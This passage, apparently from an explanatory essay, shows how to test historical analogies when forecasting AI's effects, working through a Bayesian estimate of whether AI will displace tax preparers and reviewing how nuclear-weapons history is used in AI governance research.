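| Owner who pays for the horse | accounting firm | accounting firm |
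| Customer who wants something moved | taxpayer | taxpayer |
| Outcome | preparers lose their work | preparers keep their work |

Filling in the table raises a possibility the original argument left out. If taxpayers can use the AI system themselves, they need neither the preparer nor the firm, so the owner could be displaced too.

The forecaster then lists the conditions that would lead to each outcome. Preparers will lose their work if AI can complete and check nearly any tax return for less than a preparer needs to live on, and if no new work appears that only preparers can do. They will keep it if they add something customers will pay for, such as asking about a house sale the customer forgot to mention. In this example, AI already handles simple returns cheaply, but nobody knows whether it will manage complicated ones.

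Tax preparers could also press for a law that requires a person to check and sign each return. Such a law could save many of their jobs, so a forecaster has to allow for it. Retraining could spare preparers hardship without saving their current jobs.

A forecaster can ask whether the national labour survey for December 2031 will show fewer than half as many tax preparers as the survey for December 2026. The horse hypothesis predicts a yes and the rider hypothesis predicts a no. A 40% fall would also count as a no, though the preparers probably wouldn't consider it a success.

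The forecaster now needs a starting probability, and the best source is a group of similar cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum. Team members predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, who had seen many such projects, recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

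Suppose that software has taken over the main task of 20 other occupations, and that 4 of them lost more than half of their jobs within five years. The prior odds of the horse hypothesis are then 4 to 16, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. The forecaster updates the odds with this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the horse hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rider hypothesis is true. The forecaster has four observations by the end of 2028.

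| Invented observation | Probability if preparers are the horses | Probability if they are the riders | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most returns, checking included, for less than a preparer's upkeep | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| In trials, preparers catch many expensive mistakes that AI misses | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Nearly all accounting firms use AI | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Firms have stopped hiring trainees | 60% | 30% | 2 |

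The third observation is the most likely to make the news, but its ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the odds. Firms would adopt AI whether it was replacing their preparers or helping them. Supporters of either analogy could easily mistake adoption for evidence on their side.

Multiplying everything gives

1/4 × 3 × 0.4 × 1 × 2 = 0.6.

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 0.6 become 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%. This is too high because it counts some of the evidence twice. Firms may have stopped hiring trainees because the price of an AI-made return fell, and the first row of the table already includes that fall. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely a hiring freeze would be under each hypothesis once the price has fallen. If those probabilities are 75% and 60%, the last ratio is 1.25 instead of 2, and the posterior odds fall to 0.375, a probability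 of about 27%.

Counting one observation several times would be much worse. Suppose three newspapers report the fall in price, all using the same survey. A forecaster who treats the reports as three independent observations will multiply the odds by 27 instead of 3, and get a probability of 77% instead of 27%.

A forecaster can also count the analogy twice by mistake. If the forecaster has already used the history of the horse to set the prior odds, it can't appear in the table as a new observation.

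The result depends heavily on the prior. Somebody who began at even odds would end at 60% with the same evidence, so the two forecasters would still disagree. To agree more closely, they need an observation that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. For example, accounting firms could offer customers with complicated returns a choice between AI alone and AI with a preparer for $100 extra. Suppose most customers pay the extra $100, and this outcome had a 5% probability under the horse hypothesis and 50% under the rider hypothesis. The ratio is then 0.1, which lowers the two forecasts to about 4% and 13%.

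The likelihoods are still judgments, and the arithmetic can make them look more exact than they are. Forecasters should write them down before they see the results, for the same reason that Green and Armstrong chose their rule in advance. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that their own side had expected a surprising result all along.

### Analogies that need less similarity

Some uses of history don't need this much testing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and attempts to control them. Critics object that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon and that software is harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that many of these works don't rely on close similarity. They use history to borrow concepts, find mistakes to avoid, or show that governments once took an ambitious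 idea seriously.

An analogy needs the least support when it is used only to show that something is possible. One example is enough, so a forecaster doesn't need prior odds or likelihood ratios. In the 1940s, for instance, American officials proposed that countries hand over dangerous nuclear technology to an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, but governments discussed it, which shows that they can consider such proposals.

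Toby Ord, one of the writers in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He argues that AI developers therefore shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build powerful systems, since rivals would probably be close behind. This warning is a forecast about leaks, and it should be tested with the same steps as a forecast about jobs.

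Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Many of them doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor software as inspectors monitor nuclear material. That finding is useful only if nuclear inspections work partly because inspectors can detect the material. People who reject an analogy because of a difference must therefore name a causal condition, just as its supporters must.

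Nuclear analogies also depend on what is compared to uranium. Several of the works choose advanced computer chips, because governments might control AI by controlling who gets them. But uranium's counterpart could instead be a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a company releases the weights, anyone can copy them, and controlling chips would do much less to stop people from using that model.

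Hatz also mentions that the history of nuclear technology happened only once, a limit Zaidi and Dafoe call the n=1 problem. Engines replaced horses only once too. A single history can suggest a hypothesis, but it is a poor source of prior odds. To estimate them, a forecaster needs to look at many occupations where a new machine was introduced, including those nobody writes about because little changed.
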